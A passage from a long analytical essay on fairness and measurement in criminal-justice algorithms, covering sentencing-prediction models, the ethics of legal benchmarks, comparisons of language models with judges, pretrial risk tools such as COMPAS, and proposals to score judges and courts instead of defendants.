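But agreement between virtual judges does not guarantee equal treatment of defendants. If the case descriptions contain clues about the region, all seven virtual judges could give six months for a theft in one place and nine months for the same theft in another. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared method predicts well because it can store each region's features. A better test would be to change the place names in a case and check whether the sentence changes.

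Some regional differences may also be lawful. Wang and colleagues start from the principle that criminal judgments should be uniform across China, but the fraud case depended on a threshold in Hunan's own guidelines. A model that ignored the province might treat defendants more equally but misapply the law. Someone has to decide which regional differences are legitimate before calling that model more or less fair than one that considers the province.

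### The dispute over the 2019 paper

Chen, Cai and colleagues warned that their model might learn past discrimination and that judges might rely on it too much. They recommended using it only as an anonymous check when other judges review a sentence. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked whether a conference should have published the sentencing paper at all.

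Some of their objections concern the data. The researchers had removed defendants' first names but kept surnames and other details, which could identify people, especially members of ethnic minorities or residents of thinly populated areas. The paper mentioned no ethical review and no contact with defendants or court officials. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still record the person as guilty.

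Leins and colleagues also asked how much weight judges should give the system's predictions and what biases it had learned, and suggested that decisions about human freedom may need more consideration than an algorithm can give. They recommended that researchers who publish new datasets include a statement of where the data came from and whom it could harm, but they did not propose a general rule for rejecting papers.

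*On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (Tsarapatsanis and Aletras, 2021) defends publication. Both authors had earlier worked on predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They argue that academic freedom creates a presumption in favour of research, which critics can overcome only by showing a clear and significant risk of harm. They also argue that privacy standards differ between countries, and that publishing judgments has long helped the public check the power of courts. Because the judgments were already public, they think the dataset added little to the risk.

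They considered the chance that a court would use the algorithm unethically to be almost entirely theoretical, while acknowledging that they were not experts on China. That judgement was already questionable in 2021, because Chen, Cai and colleagues had recommended a use in court, and it is harder to defend now. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (June 2026) that an AI system launched in Shenzhen's courts in 2024 had assisted in more than 600,000 cases. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, judges already use tools that predict articles and charges. Neither source shows that courts let a model set prison terms, and Yicai stresses that only judges can bear responsibility for a decision. But researchers can no longer assume that courts won't use such work.

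Another defence is that a model of judges' behaviour can help people study judges. Wang and colleagues used the disputed model to look for inconsistency between courts. For that purpose, even an unjust past sentence is the right label, because the aim is to learn what the court did. This justifies building the model for research, but not using its predictions as advice. The privacy objections remain, because a study of judges uses the same defendants' records.

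### Whether a benchmark of ethics needs moral facts

A past sentence is evidence of what a judge did, but people who use it as a right answer often assume that the judge was right. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the AI researcher Alexandra Sasha Luccioni (2022) examine a similar assumption in attempts to test whether AI systems behave ethically. They argue that no benchmark can test this.

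Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A researcher could turn the answers into a benchmark by scoring a model on how closely it matches the average response. But the responses show what people say they would choose, which may not be right. Researchers have also tried to use philosophers' dilemmas as test questions, but many of these are meant to bring out conflicts between moral theories and have no agreed solution.

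LaCroix and Luccioni then ask what would make an answer correct. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. Among philosophers who disagree, some think moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think they are all false. According to LaCroix and Luccioni, anyone who builds a benchmark of ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. They object that researchers treat realism, a disputed theory, as settled, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

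LaCroix and Luccioni say that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if moral realism were false, but that is true only if the benchmark claims to measure objective morality. A spelling test has right answers even though spelling is a matter of convention. Similarly, someone who rejects moral facts could test whether a model follows a published code of conduct. LaCroix and Luccioni would probably accept this, since they recommend that researchers talk about values and state whose values they mean.

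Two realists may agree that there is a correct sentence for a theft but disagree about what it is. When a model's answer differs from the label, neither can show the other which is wrong. The practical objection to such a benchmark therefore holds even if correct sentences exist, because there is no agreed answer key.

This version of the argument is easier to defend, but it rules out less. People with very different moral theories can agree that a court should not add a year to a sentence because of the defendant's surname. A benchmark could test for that without settling the nature of ethics, though it could not determine how severe sentences should be.

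LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that even if everyone agreed on the answers, no dataset could include every rare situation that occurs in real life. If a situation arises once in 10,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. In ethics, a mistake in such a situation may do serious harm. This is a good reason not to certify a system as ethical just because it passed a test. But tests of aircraft software and medical devices have the same problem, and a test that misses rare failures can still find common ones.

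### What legal authority can settle

The argument seems not to apply to law, because courts have the authority to settle disputes that moral philosophers cannot. In the fraud case, the man's sentence was three years because the judge ordered it, whether or not anyone else agreed. Questions about what the court ordered therefore have correct answers that a benchmark can use.

But a court order can have legal force and still be mistaken, which is why many legal systems allow appeals. One could argue that the highest court's ruling cannot be mistaken, because no further legal fact remains for it to get wrong. The label would then always be correct, but only in the sense that it matches what the court decided. Sentences of six months and nine months for the same theft would both be correct, so no one could use the benchmark to decide which court to follow.

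The law gives clear answers to some parts of a sentencing question. In the fraud case, the article and Hunan's threshold set the normal range at three to ten years. A benchmark could check whether a model identifies the right article, threshold and range. Within that range, the judge had discretion, and four years might have been as lawful as three. A benchmark that accepted only three years would treat one judge's choice as a legal requirement. Accepting the whole range would avoid this, but the benchmark would then test only whether a sentence is lawful, not which lawful sentence is better.

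Experts may disagree about a case even before they choose a sentence. Chen, Li and colleagues asked three legal experts to rate how well their model had identified the relevant factors in 200 cases, and the experts' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.64. *Man and machine* notes that the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently harder to measure than a missed court date. Missed court dates and arrests are poor measures of flight and crime, but evaluators can agree on whether they occurred.

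### Language models and judges on the same case

Recent experiments avoid needing an answer key by giving the same case to people and language models, changing one feature, and measuring how the decisions change. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the defendant's portrayal did not. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had responded similarly, while professional judges had been influenced by the portrayal. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed.

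In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another comparison, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner suggested that this strength might also be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students, who apply rules just as rigidly, to be judges.

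The largest of these comparisons covers about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a legal rule conflicted with a just result. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

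Asking a model to predict a judge's decision, instead of making its own, made it somewhat less rigid. The wording of the question therefore affects what a sentencing benchmark measures. A model might apply the rule when deciding a case itself but predict that a judge would make an exception. If the benchmark uses the judge's decision as the label, a correct prediction will score better, regardless of which answer is legally sounder.

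Language models can follow rules rigidly and still be biased. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compares five models with results from human subjects. The models showed less of a halo effect, the tendency to let prestige influence other judgements about a person, but were more inclined to see people as virtuous because they are victims. The results also differed between models and between repeated runs of the same model, so the consistency that Katz and Zamir found may not extend to other tasks. The models in all these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

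These experiments measure which facts change a decision. People still have to say which facts should change it, so the experiments don't show that either the judges or the models decided correctly. The models did better than the judges if sympathy for a war criminal is an improper influence, but worse if mercy is part of a judge's job.

For some legal questions, ordinary opinion may be a suitable standard. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, for example in disputes about accidents or contracts. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study comparing chatbots with people on such questions. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Survey answers are better labels here than in the Moral Machine, because the legal test itself refers to ordinary people. But a court may use the standard to say how people should behave,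 and a careless habit is still unreasonable even if most people share it.

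## Whether such benchmarks do wrong, and what refusing to measure costs

A benchmark could have accurate labels and still wrong the people whose cases it contains. Bao and colleagues' fifth premise is that presenting scores as evidence about justice does harm, but they named no court or legislature that had acted on a benchmark result. Other critics have made broader ethical charges, some against benchmarks and some against the risk tools that benchmarks test. The table lists four of these charges, each with a claim about what happens and a reason it would be wrong.

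| Charge | What happens | Why it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned authority | A good test result makes a tool, and the court that uses it, look objective | Nobody should trust an institution with people's liberty on evidence that doesn't support that trust |
| Use without consent | Researchers and companies build tests from defendants' records without asking, and defendants bear the mistakes | It is unfair to use people for others' benefit and leave them with the costs |
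| Misplaced power | Whoever picks the label, cutoff and metric settles part of the question of who goes to jail | Only people who answer to the public should settle it |
| Judgement by group | A score reports how often similar people had an outcome | A court should judge people on their own conduct and circumstances |

These objections are independent. A county could get every defendant's consent and still judge them by group statistics. A legislature could choose the label and cutoff itself and still trust the score too much.

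### Unearned authority

*The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) makes the charge about authority against the tools themselves. The share of Americans living in a place with a pretrial risk tool rose from 10% to 25% in the four years to 2017. Green attributes this growth largely to a crisis of legitimacy, in which courts accused of racism needed a way to look neutral. Probation officers, for instance, have told researchers that risk scores give them defensible grounds for a decision and make them less vulnerable to criticism.

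Green borrows the phrase "losing by winning" from legal scholars who noticed that a procedural victory can strengthen the institution it was meant to change. Detaining people because they might commit a crime was controversial when the US Supreme Court allowed it in 1987. A tool presented as a fairer way to choose those people makes the practice look normal. Green compares this to the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which introduced mandatory guidelines to reduce racial disparities. The guidelines moved power from judges to prosecutors, and both incarceration and disparities grew.

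Green judges reforms by whether they reduce reliance on prison, with abolition as the long-term aim. Someone who thinks some detention is justified could accept these facts and still see a more accurate way of choosing whom to detain as progress. The parallel with 1984 shows that a procedural reform can backfire, but Green doesn't measure whether risk tools have weakened support for other reforms. The authority of a score can also protect leniency, as it may have done for Virginia's sex offenders.

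Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that judges have to give at least a nominal reason for a decision, whereas people accept an unexplained algorithm if its accuracy score is satisfactory. On this view, a test result replaces an explanation and turns a political dispute about whom courts punish into a technical one.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce jailing before trial, was a prominent supporter of risk tools and had encouraged courts to adopt them, but it came to share these doubts. In 2017 several criminal defence organisations were still saying that concerns about bias should guide the use of the tools and not deter it, as Green (2018) noted. In February 2020 the institute withdrew its support in the *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). It had always opposed using the tools to decide on detention, and it now also opposed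 using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews and electronic monitoring. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reported that, a few weeks earlier, the Ohio Supreme Court had dropped a proposal to require that all judges in the state receive risk scores.

The Pretrial Justice Institute argued that the data reflect structural racism, so using them deepens it. It also argued from experience. Some places that followed its advice released many more people and many did not, but racial disparities persisted in both. The institute credited the successful places' results to a commitment to jailing fewer people and to help with problems such as transport. It later added, in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), that the tools label people "risky" even when they are likely to succeed. Green cites highest-risk categories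 with rearrest rates as low as 3.8%.

An informal comparison of places cannot separate the tool's effect from other differences between them. But the statement is good evidence that a well-informed supporter had expected more from the tools than they delivered. Other specialists disagreed with the reversal. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) defended the tools against organisations that had changed sides. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from NAPSA, the association of pretrial services agencies, reports that most studies found no bias or disparities in the tools. But a study that used rearrest as its outcome could not have detected bias in the arrests themselves.

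### Records, consent and errors

Nobody asked the people in the COMPAS dataset whether they wanted to be used as test cases, and researchers have since used their records for purposes very different from ProPublica's audit.

For example, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, paid online workers to read descriptions of real defendants and guess whether each would be rearrested. Some descriptions came from the COMPAS dataset, and others came from a different instrument and included details such as "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work". A person who discusses their drinking in an official assessment has little reason to expect that strangers will later earn bonuses for guessing whether they were rearrested.

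However, a strict consent rule would also harm people by making audits like ProPublica's impractical. ProPublica could hardly have obtained permission from thousands of people, and those who agreed might have differed from those who refused. The audit used the records to check an institution on behalf of people like those in the files, which is a much better reason to use them than convenience in demonstrating a new algorithm.

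The charge also combines harms to two groups. The people in an old dataset lose privacy, but a model's mistake about them usually doesn't affect them, because their cases are over. Mistakes harm future defendants, and only if a court uses the model. A benchmark made entirely of simulated people would remove the privacy problem but do nothing to protect future defendants from those mistakes.

### Who decides what the test rewards

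Few people would want a software company to decide who counts as dangerous, but an agency that buys a tool may unknowingly let the company do so through the tool's label and cutoffs. The inputs to a score also involve judgement. Green describes a man in New York who was denied parole in 2016 after a coordinator answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although the man had had no infractions in ten years.

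Secrecy strengthens the charge. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, while warning that nobody had validated the instrument on Wisconsin's population. It also upheld the developer's trade secret claim, which limited what defendants could learn about the people used to calibrate the scores. Slobogin (2026) argues in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that this secrecy conflicts with the ordinary rule that expert evidence must fit the case.

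Officials can also keep control of a tool and use it badly. After police in New Jersey rearrested several people whom courts had released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017 the US immigration enforcement agency changed its own tool to recommend detention in every case. Public officials held the power in both examples, and the tool made their policy look like an individual assessment.

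Legislatures might remedy this by making the choices themselves. Slobogin argues that they should define which outcome matters, over what period, how likely it must be, and whether a milder measure would prevent it. At present, many laws require a risk of violence, but many instruments predict any crime or count simple assaults as violent. If the law specified these details, test designers would have fewer to invent.

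Legal authority might still not be enough. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) distinguishes a valid model from a legitimate one. Around 1970, New York's fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation to study where to put fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but political opposition and disputes with the unions greatly reduced the effect of its recommendations. Meinard and Tsoukiàs say that advice is legitimate when its justification convinces the people involved and the advisers have actively looked for objections. A contest whose organizers never consult the people it scores would fail the second condition even if a legislature had approved every formula.

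### Judging one person by other people's records

Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and justice, argues in its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the most specific thing a risk tool can establish about a defendant is that they share characteristics with a higher-risk group. Several American courts have excluded statistical evidence of risk for this reason. A justice of the Minnesota Supreme Court wrote that statistics about other people's violence were irrelevant to the defendant.

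The argument is much older than the software. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that the person will either reoffend or not, for reasons found in their own life. Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave the standard reply, that if every patient were unique in the relevant sense, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients.

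Slobogin applies Hill's point to courts. An expert who says a defendant seems dangerous relies on training and experience, which both come from other people. So does a judge who thinks people who have missed two court dates tend not to come back. If courts excluded everything learned from others, experts could hardly testify at all. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *Diaz v. United States*, where it allowed testimony that most drug couriers know what they are carrying.

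The reply refutes the claim that group evidence is always irrelevant, but not two narrower objections. Group evidence is relevant only if the group resembles the defendant, and an instrument developed on psychiatric patients may be of little use for assessing someone accused of theft. Upturn also points out that a risk score doesn't show whether detention is the only way to get this person to court or keep others safe.

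### Against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) combine several of these concerns into a case against predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS. The table lists the seven flaws they describe, with examples they cite.

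| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Higher bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely |
| The label differs from what people care about | A health tool predicted the cost of care in place of the need for it |
| The training data differ from the place of use | Some places that use the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data |
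| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, and a later study measured 0.63 |
| Performance differs between groups | Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after reports of racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People adapt to the measure | COMPAS asks whether some people deserve rough treatment, and defendants can guess the best answer |

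Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. Some of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or from their own reasoning, so the count is better evidence that the flaws are a common danger than that each tool has all seven. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. In the draft they call these systems "presumptively illegitimate", whereas in the abstract of the journal version (2024) they say that the systems fail on their own terms.

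The draft imagines a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a risk score, to make familiar systems look strange. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, families can't plan because nobody knows when a teenager will qualify, and those who fail don't know why. Most readers will dislike the scheme, but the alternative to it is a clear rule that treats everyone alike. The alternative to a pretrial score is often a judge's private forecast, which a defendant may find just as hard to predict or challenge.

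The child protection trial also counts against a general verdict of failure, because injuries to children fell even though the tool's label was doubtful. The seven flaws are good reasons to demand evidence before using a tool, but they can't replace that evidence. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that some applications may overcome the flaws.

The sepsis tool comes closest to the evidence that Bao and colleagues' fifth premise lacked. Hundreds of hospitals used a product whose advertised accuracy was much too high, which suggests that a test score can influence institutions that should know better. But it doesn't show a court relying on a research leaderboard, and the problem was revealed only by another measurement of accuracy.

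### Oppression and benchmarks in general

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) criticise benchmarking itself. They find in AI evaluation four of the five "faces" of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Exploitation transfers the benefits of some people's work to others. Marginalisation excludes people from taking part, while powerlessness means people can take part but have no say over the terms. Cultural imperialism presents one group's standards as everyone's.

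Branford and Kraft write about AI benchmarking in general, mostly for language models, and many of the people they think it harms are researchers. A small laboratory may have to compete on a leaderboard that a richer one designed, which requires more computing power than the small laboratory can afford. Their account also includes people who label data for low pay, users whose languages the tests cover poorly, and a public that has to take the scores on trust. They call the result an avoidable structural injustice. Most participants mean well, but the companies with the power to change the system continue to benefit from it.

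Powerlessness is the concern that applies most readily to criminal justice. A researcher who dislikes a leaderboard can work on something else, even if their career suffers, but a defendant can't choose another court. NIJ also excluded everyone not recorded as Black or white from its contest, which resembles marginalisation, although it did so to protect privacy. The argument about laboratories competing for prestige has much less to do with defendants, and Branford and Kraft's conclusion is not a finding about courts.

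### Building, ranking and relying

Building a benchmark, publishing a ranking and relying on the result may be wrong for different reasons, and different people often do each one. Building a benchmark involves collecting records, so privacy and consent matter even if nobody looks at a score. A builder who keeps the data secure, consults people with experience of the courts and limits access may do nothing wrong, even if someone else later misuses the results.

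Publishing a ranking adds a claim about which system is better. The wrong at this stage is usually that the claim misleads, which can happen even with a well-made test. Branford and Kraft cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company had used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. In the NIJ contest, the fault was in the formula, which let officials announce fairness prizes for forecasts that labelled nobody high risk. A ranking would mostly avoid the charge about authority if its publishers stated the label, population and cutoff and made no claim about justice.

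People can lose their liberty when officials rely on a result. The objection about group statistics applies only then, because nobody is judged by a score that no official reads. Most of the harm from errors also arises only then. A judge who follows a score without asking what it predicts is responsible for that choice, whatever the vendor promised.

The earlier participants aren't always innocent, though. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue in *Making a Murderer* that risk scores can affect whether people reoffend, and that developers and users therefore both have a duty to find out how a tool interacts with its surroundings. A researcher who publishes a ranking and recommends the winner to courts is more responsible for the outcome than one who warns against using it there.

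### The case against refusing to measure

Judges forecast behaviour whether or not anyone gives them a risk score. They also differ widely, as the release rates in New York and Kentucky showed. Few courts check how often a judge's forecasts come true. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. If a county refuses to measure forecasts because measurement is imperfect, judges still make them, and no one records the errors.

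Critics learned much of what they know about the tools through measurement. ProPublica's audit depended on recorded scores, and Wang and colleagues agree that formal tools can make discrimination easier to see. Nobody could have calculated false positive rates for judges who wrote down no forecasts. A general refusal to test would also help vendors, since their claims of accuracy would go unchallenged. Developers couldn't even meet the demand to justify their tools unless someone tested them.

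Defenders can add almost a century of comparisons between people and statistical rules. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men whom Illinois was considering for parole. He listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, and gave one point for each that was favourable. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists:

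| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, while Burgess's points gave a forecast for every man. Burgess hoped his method would make parole more liberal and less political.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies of this kind in a 1954 book and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than experts and often better. Later reviews supported his conclusion. A 2000 review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons. The rule was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical rules and 10% favoured experts.

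A widely reported study, however, appeared to show that COMPAS added little, because people with no legal training could predict reoffending almost as accurately. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave each of 400 online workers 50 short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS dataset and asked whether each person would reoffend within two years. The workers were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

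Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. But they suspected that the original design had helped the human participants, who saw only five facts about each defendant, learned after every guess whether they were right, and judged a group in which almost half had been rearrested. A judge sees far more information, seldom learns whether a prediction was right, and often deals with less common outcomes.

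In further experiments, Lin and colleagues changed these conditions. When the outcome was rearrest for violent crime, which happened to 11% of people, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. But predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also be right 89% of the time, so COMPAS did well by avoiding false alarms, and its accuracy is little evidence that it can identify dangerous people.

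A test of how well people rank others by risk is more informative. Lin and colleagues used records from a south-western state where 9% of people returned to prison, and gave participants 15 facts about each person and no feedback. The half whom participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected from random selection. The half that an existing instrument rated riskiest contained 74%. In another state the difference was much smaller, with 57% for participants and 62% for the instrument. The participants were online workers, so the experiment can't show how experienced judges would have done. The New York data on judges' own decisions are more direct evidence that many judges misjudge risk.

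### How the scoring favours the statistical rule

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence and explains it by how the contests are set up. The outcome comes from a short list, both sides have the same recorded facts, and each forecaster is scored on the average over all cases. Under those conditions, statistical rules win almost by definition. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the method of evaluation determines the best procedure.

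Take all the defendants with the same recorded facts, and let q be the share who miss court. If a forecaster gives each of them the probability p, the average squared error is

error = q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The error is lowest when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate. Suppose 30 out of 100 such defendants miss court. A rule that forecasts 30% for everyone has an error of 0.21. A judge who goes by feeling and forecasts 50% for half of them and 10% for the other half has an error of 0.25 if those feelings are unrelated to who misses court.

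The judge can win by knowing something that the records omit. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. If the judge learns that 10 of the 100 defendants will be in hospital on the court date, and forecasts 100% for them and 22% for the rest, the error falls to about 0.16. Meehl didn't deny that experts notice such things, but he replied that someone should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right, which again evaluates the expert by an average.

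The historical results still have value despite this argument. The best forecast depends on rates that nobody knows in advance, so a rule can still predict less accurately than a person, and Recht warns that rules become outdated without constant maintenance. A judge who has the same facts as the rule and wants to predict the same outcome also can't use the argument to excuse worse predictions.

It does undermine the claim that better forecasts lead to better decisions. A test of missed court dates doesn't measure how well a decision serves a judge's other aims, such as keeping a family together. Recht observes that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. Too many mechanical rules can also erode expertise and make officials complacent. So the evidence supports using statistical forecasts when a court has a narrow question about a recorded outcome,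 but it doesn't establish how much of a bail decision is such a question.

### A county that must decide tomorrow

Suppose a county's contract for a pretrial risk tool ends tomorrow. The vendor reports an AUC of 0.70 from another state. Nobody has run a trial in the county, and there is no time to run one. Doing nothing is also a choice, because the county's judges would then hear the next day's cases without scores.

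The Pretrial Justice Institute would tell the county to drop the tool, and Wang and colleagues would say that the vendor hasn't met its burden of proof. But Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm, so the county has to ask what would replace the tool. Poor defendants might be worse off if judges returned to a fixed schedule of money bail, which the institute also opposes.

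The forecasting studies and the vendor's AUC, which a defender of the tool would cite in recommending renewal, show that the scores probably contain information about rearrest or missed court dates. The county can't learn from them whether the tool sends more or fewer people to jail. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) found no evidence that such tools reduce public safety, but found it unclear whether they usually lead to large and lasting reductions in jailing.

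A one-day check of the county's own files can help. Suppose the county has 1,000 cases a year, and cases from before it adopted the tool suggest that the tool's recommendation would be harsher than the judge's decision in 200 cases and more lenient in 50. If judges follow the tool in about one in ten disagreements, as the two PSA trials suggest, it adds cash bail for about 20 people a year and removes it for about 5. Without the tool, about 15 fewer people a year would get cash bail. If the figures were reversed, about 15 more would, though the vendor's AUC could be 0.70 in both situations.

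The county could also renew the contract but use the tool only to recommend release. It would stop showing judges high scores or using them to justify bail, monitoring or detention. In the first situation, this would remove cash bail for about 5 people a year without adding it for anyone. Using the tool only for release is also easier to justify morally. Wang and colleagues note that a system that imposes burdens needs more justification than one that offers opportunities, and the objection to judging people by a group is weaker when the judgement leads to their release.

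Victims may object that a mistaken release also imposes a burden, and the county would have to weigh that risk openly. Judges might also learn to treat a missing recommendation as a warning, so that it works like a high score. This would be less likely if a rule guaranteed everyone without a recommendation a prompt hearing, with a lawyer and a decision based on their own circumstances.

Such hearings take time that courts may not have. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, writes that reforms in New York stall partly because they require overworked staff to examine cases and alternatives more closely, and that hiring enough people would be prohibitively expensive. If the county can't afford hearings for everyone, it could begin with the people it would otherwise jail. The vendor could still argue for using high scores again, but it would need evidence that restrictions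 based on them prevent serious harm in this county and that milder measures would not.

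## Measuring courts and prosecutors instead of defendants

A court's files on defendants also record what judges and prosecutors did. A bail file shows how much money a judge demanded, and a sentencing file shows the term the judge imposed. *Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) proposes that fairness researchers use such records to examine the people who hold power in the courts. The phrase comes from anthropology, where "studying up" means researching elites. Movva similarly proposes that data science examine how the system treats communities instead of trying to quantify a person's criminality.

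### A risk score for judges

The proposal grew out of a project described in *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022). In 2016, a research team planned to build a platform on which court administrators could audit risk tools for accuracy and bias. The team invited community organisers to help design it, but the organisers declined. They said that the tools examined only people awaiting trial and ignored a punitive courtroom culture, and that the same data could show how judges make release decisions. The team then built a tool that scores judges.

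*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a tool that predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution instead of a defendant's failure to appear. In the jurisdiction the team studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review it if the person is still in jail a day later. The team counted a failure whenever someone stayed in jail for more than 48 hours on bail they could not pay. Courts record defendants' personal details but not judges', so the team searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education. The model's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.664 for the PSA. The two tools predict different outcomes, so the gap doesn't show that judges are easier to predict than defendants.

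The label is also open to dispute because it infers a constitutional violation from how long someone stays in jail. A judge who held a proper review and had lawful reasons to keep the bail unchanged would still count as failing. MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the tool a speculative project, and the tool works better as an argument about risk assessment than as a way to measure judges. Most people would object to investigating a judge because of marital status, and might then ask why a court should use similar facts about a defendant.

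Researchers can compare judges' past decisions without making a forecast. Axios' *Researchers say AI tools could make justice systems more just* (2020) describes a study of requests to waive the $400 fee for filing a federal lawsuit. In one district, some judges approved less than 20% of requests and others more than 80%. If the judges received similar requests, they cannot all have been applying the same standard. A researcher can conclude this without knowing which requests should have been approved.

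### The risk of an unusually long federal sentence

Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, estimate the risk that the federal courts pose to a defendant. Their model predicts whether someone will receive an "especially lengthy" sentence, using only facts that should make no difference to the sentence. Aaron Horowitz and Kristian Lum worked on both this paper and the 2021 paper by Bao and colleagues.

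Federal guidelines combine the seriousness of an offence with the person's criminal history to give a range of months in prison. Judges have been free to depart from the range since 2005. In 2017 the US Sentencing Commission found that Black men received sentences 19.1% longer on average than white men in similar situations.

The researchers used 57,080 sentences from 2016 and 2017 and divided the recorded facts into two lists.

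| Treated as legally relevant | Treated as legally irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Offence and number of counts | Defendant's race, gender, age, education and citizenship |
| Criminal history | Judge's race and gender, and the party of the president who appointed the judge |
| Guideline range and the adjustments behind it | Court district and month of the sentence |
| Minimum and maximum terms set by law | Whether there was a plea agreement |

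No court record says which sentences were too long, so the researchers had to create that label. Their first model uses the relevant facts to estimate the average sentence for cases like this one, and the spread (standard deviation) around that average. It flags a sentence if

sentence > average + 1.28 × spread

In a normal distribution, the top 10% lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If similar cases average 60 months with a standard deviation of 10, the model flags sentences above about 73 months. If the standard deviation is 30, it flags only those above about 98 months, because judges' sentences vary more in such cases. The model accounted for about 89% of the variation in sentences held out for testing. It flagged about 6% of sentences instead of 10%, apparently because it overestimated the standard deviation.

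A second model predicts the flag from the irrelevant facts. Its AUC was 0.64, which is "good" by the field's usual standards and close to the AUCs of tools that courts already use. Among the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk, about 12% received a flagged sentence, roughly four times the share in the lowest fifth.

In this model the AUC is also a finding about the courts. If judges considered only the relevant facts, and the first model captured all of them correctly, the irrelevant facts would predict nothing and the AUC would be about 0.5. An AUC of 0.64 therefore suggests that something else affects who gets a long sentence. That could be bias or legitimate information that the dataset lacks, such as evidence heard at trial. For example, a district that handles unusually cruel versions of an offence would look harsh even if its judges sentenced fairly.

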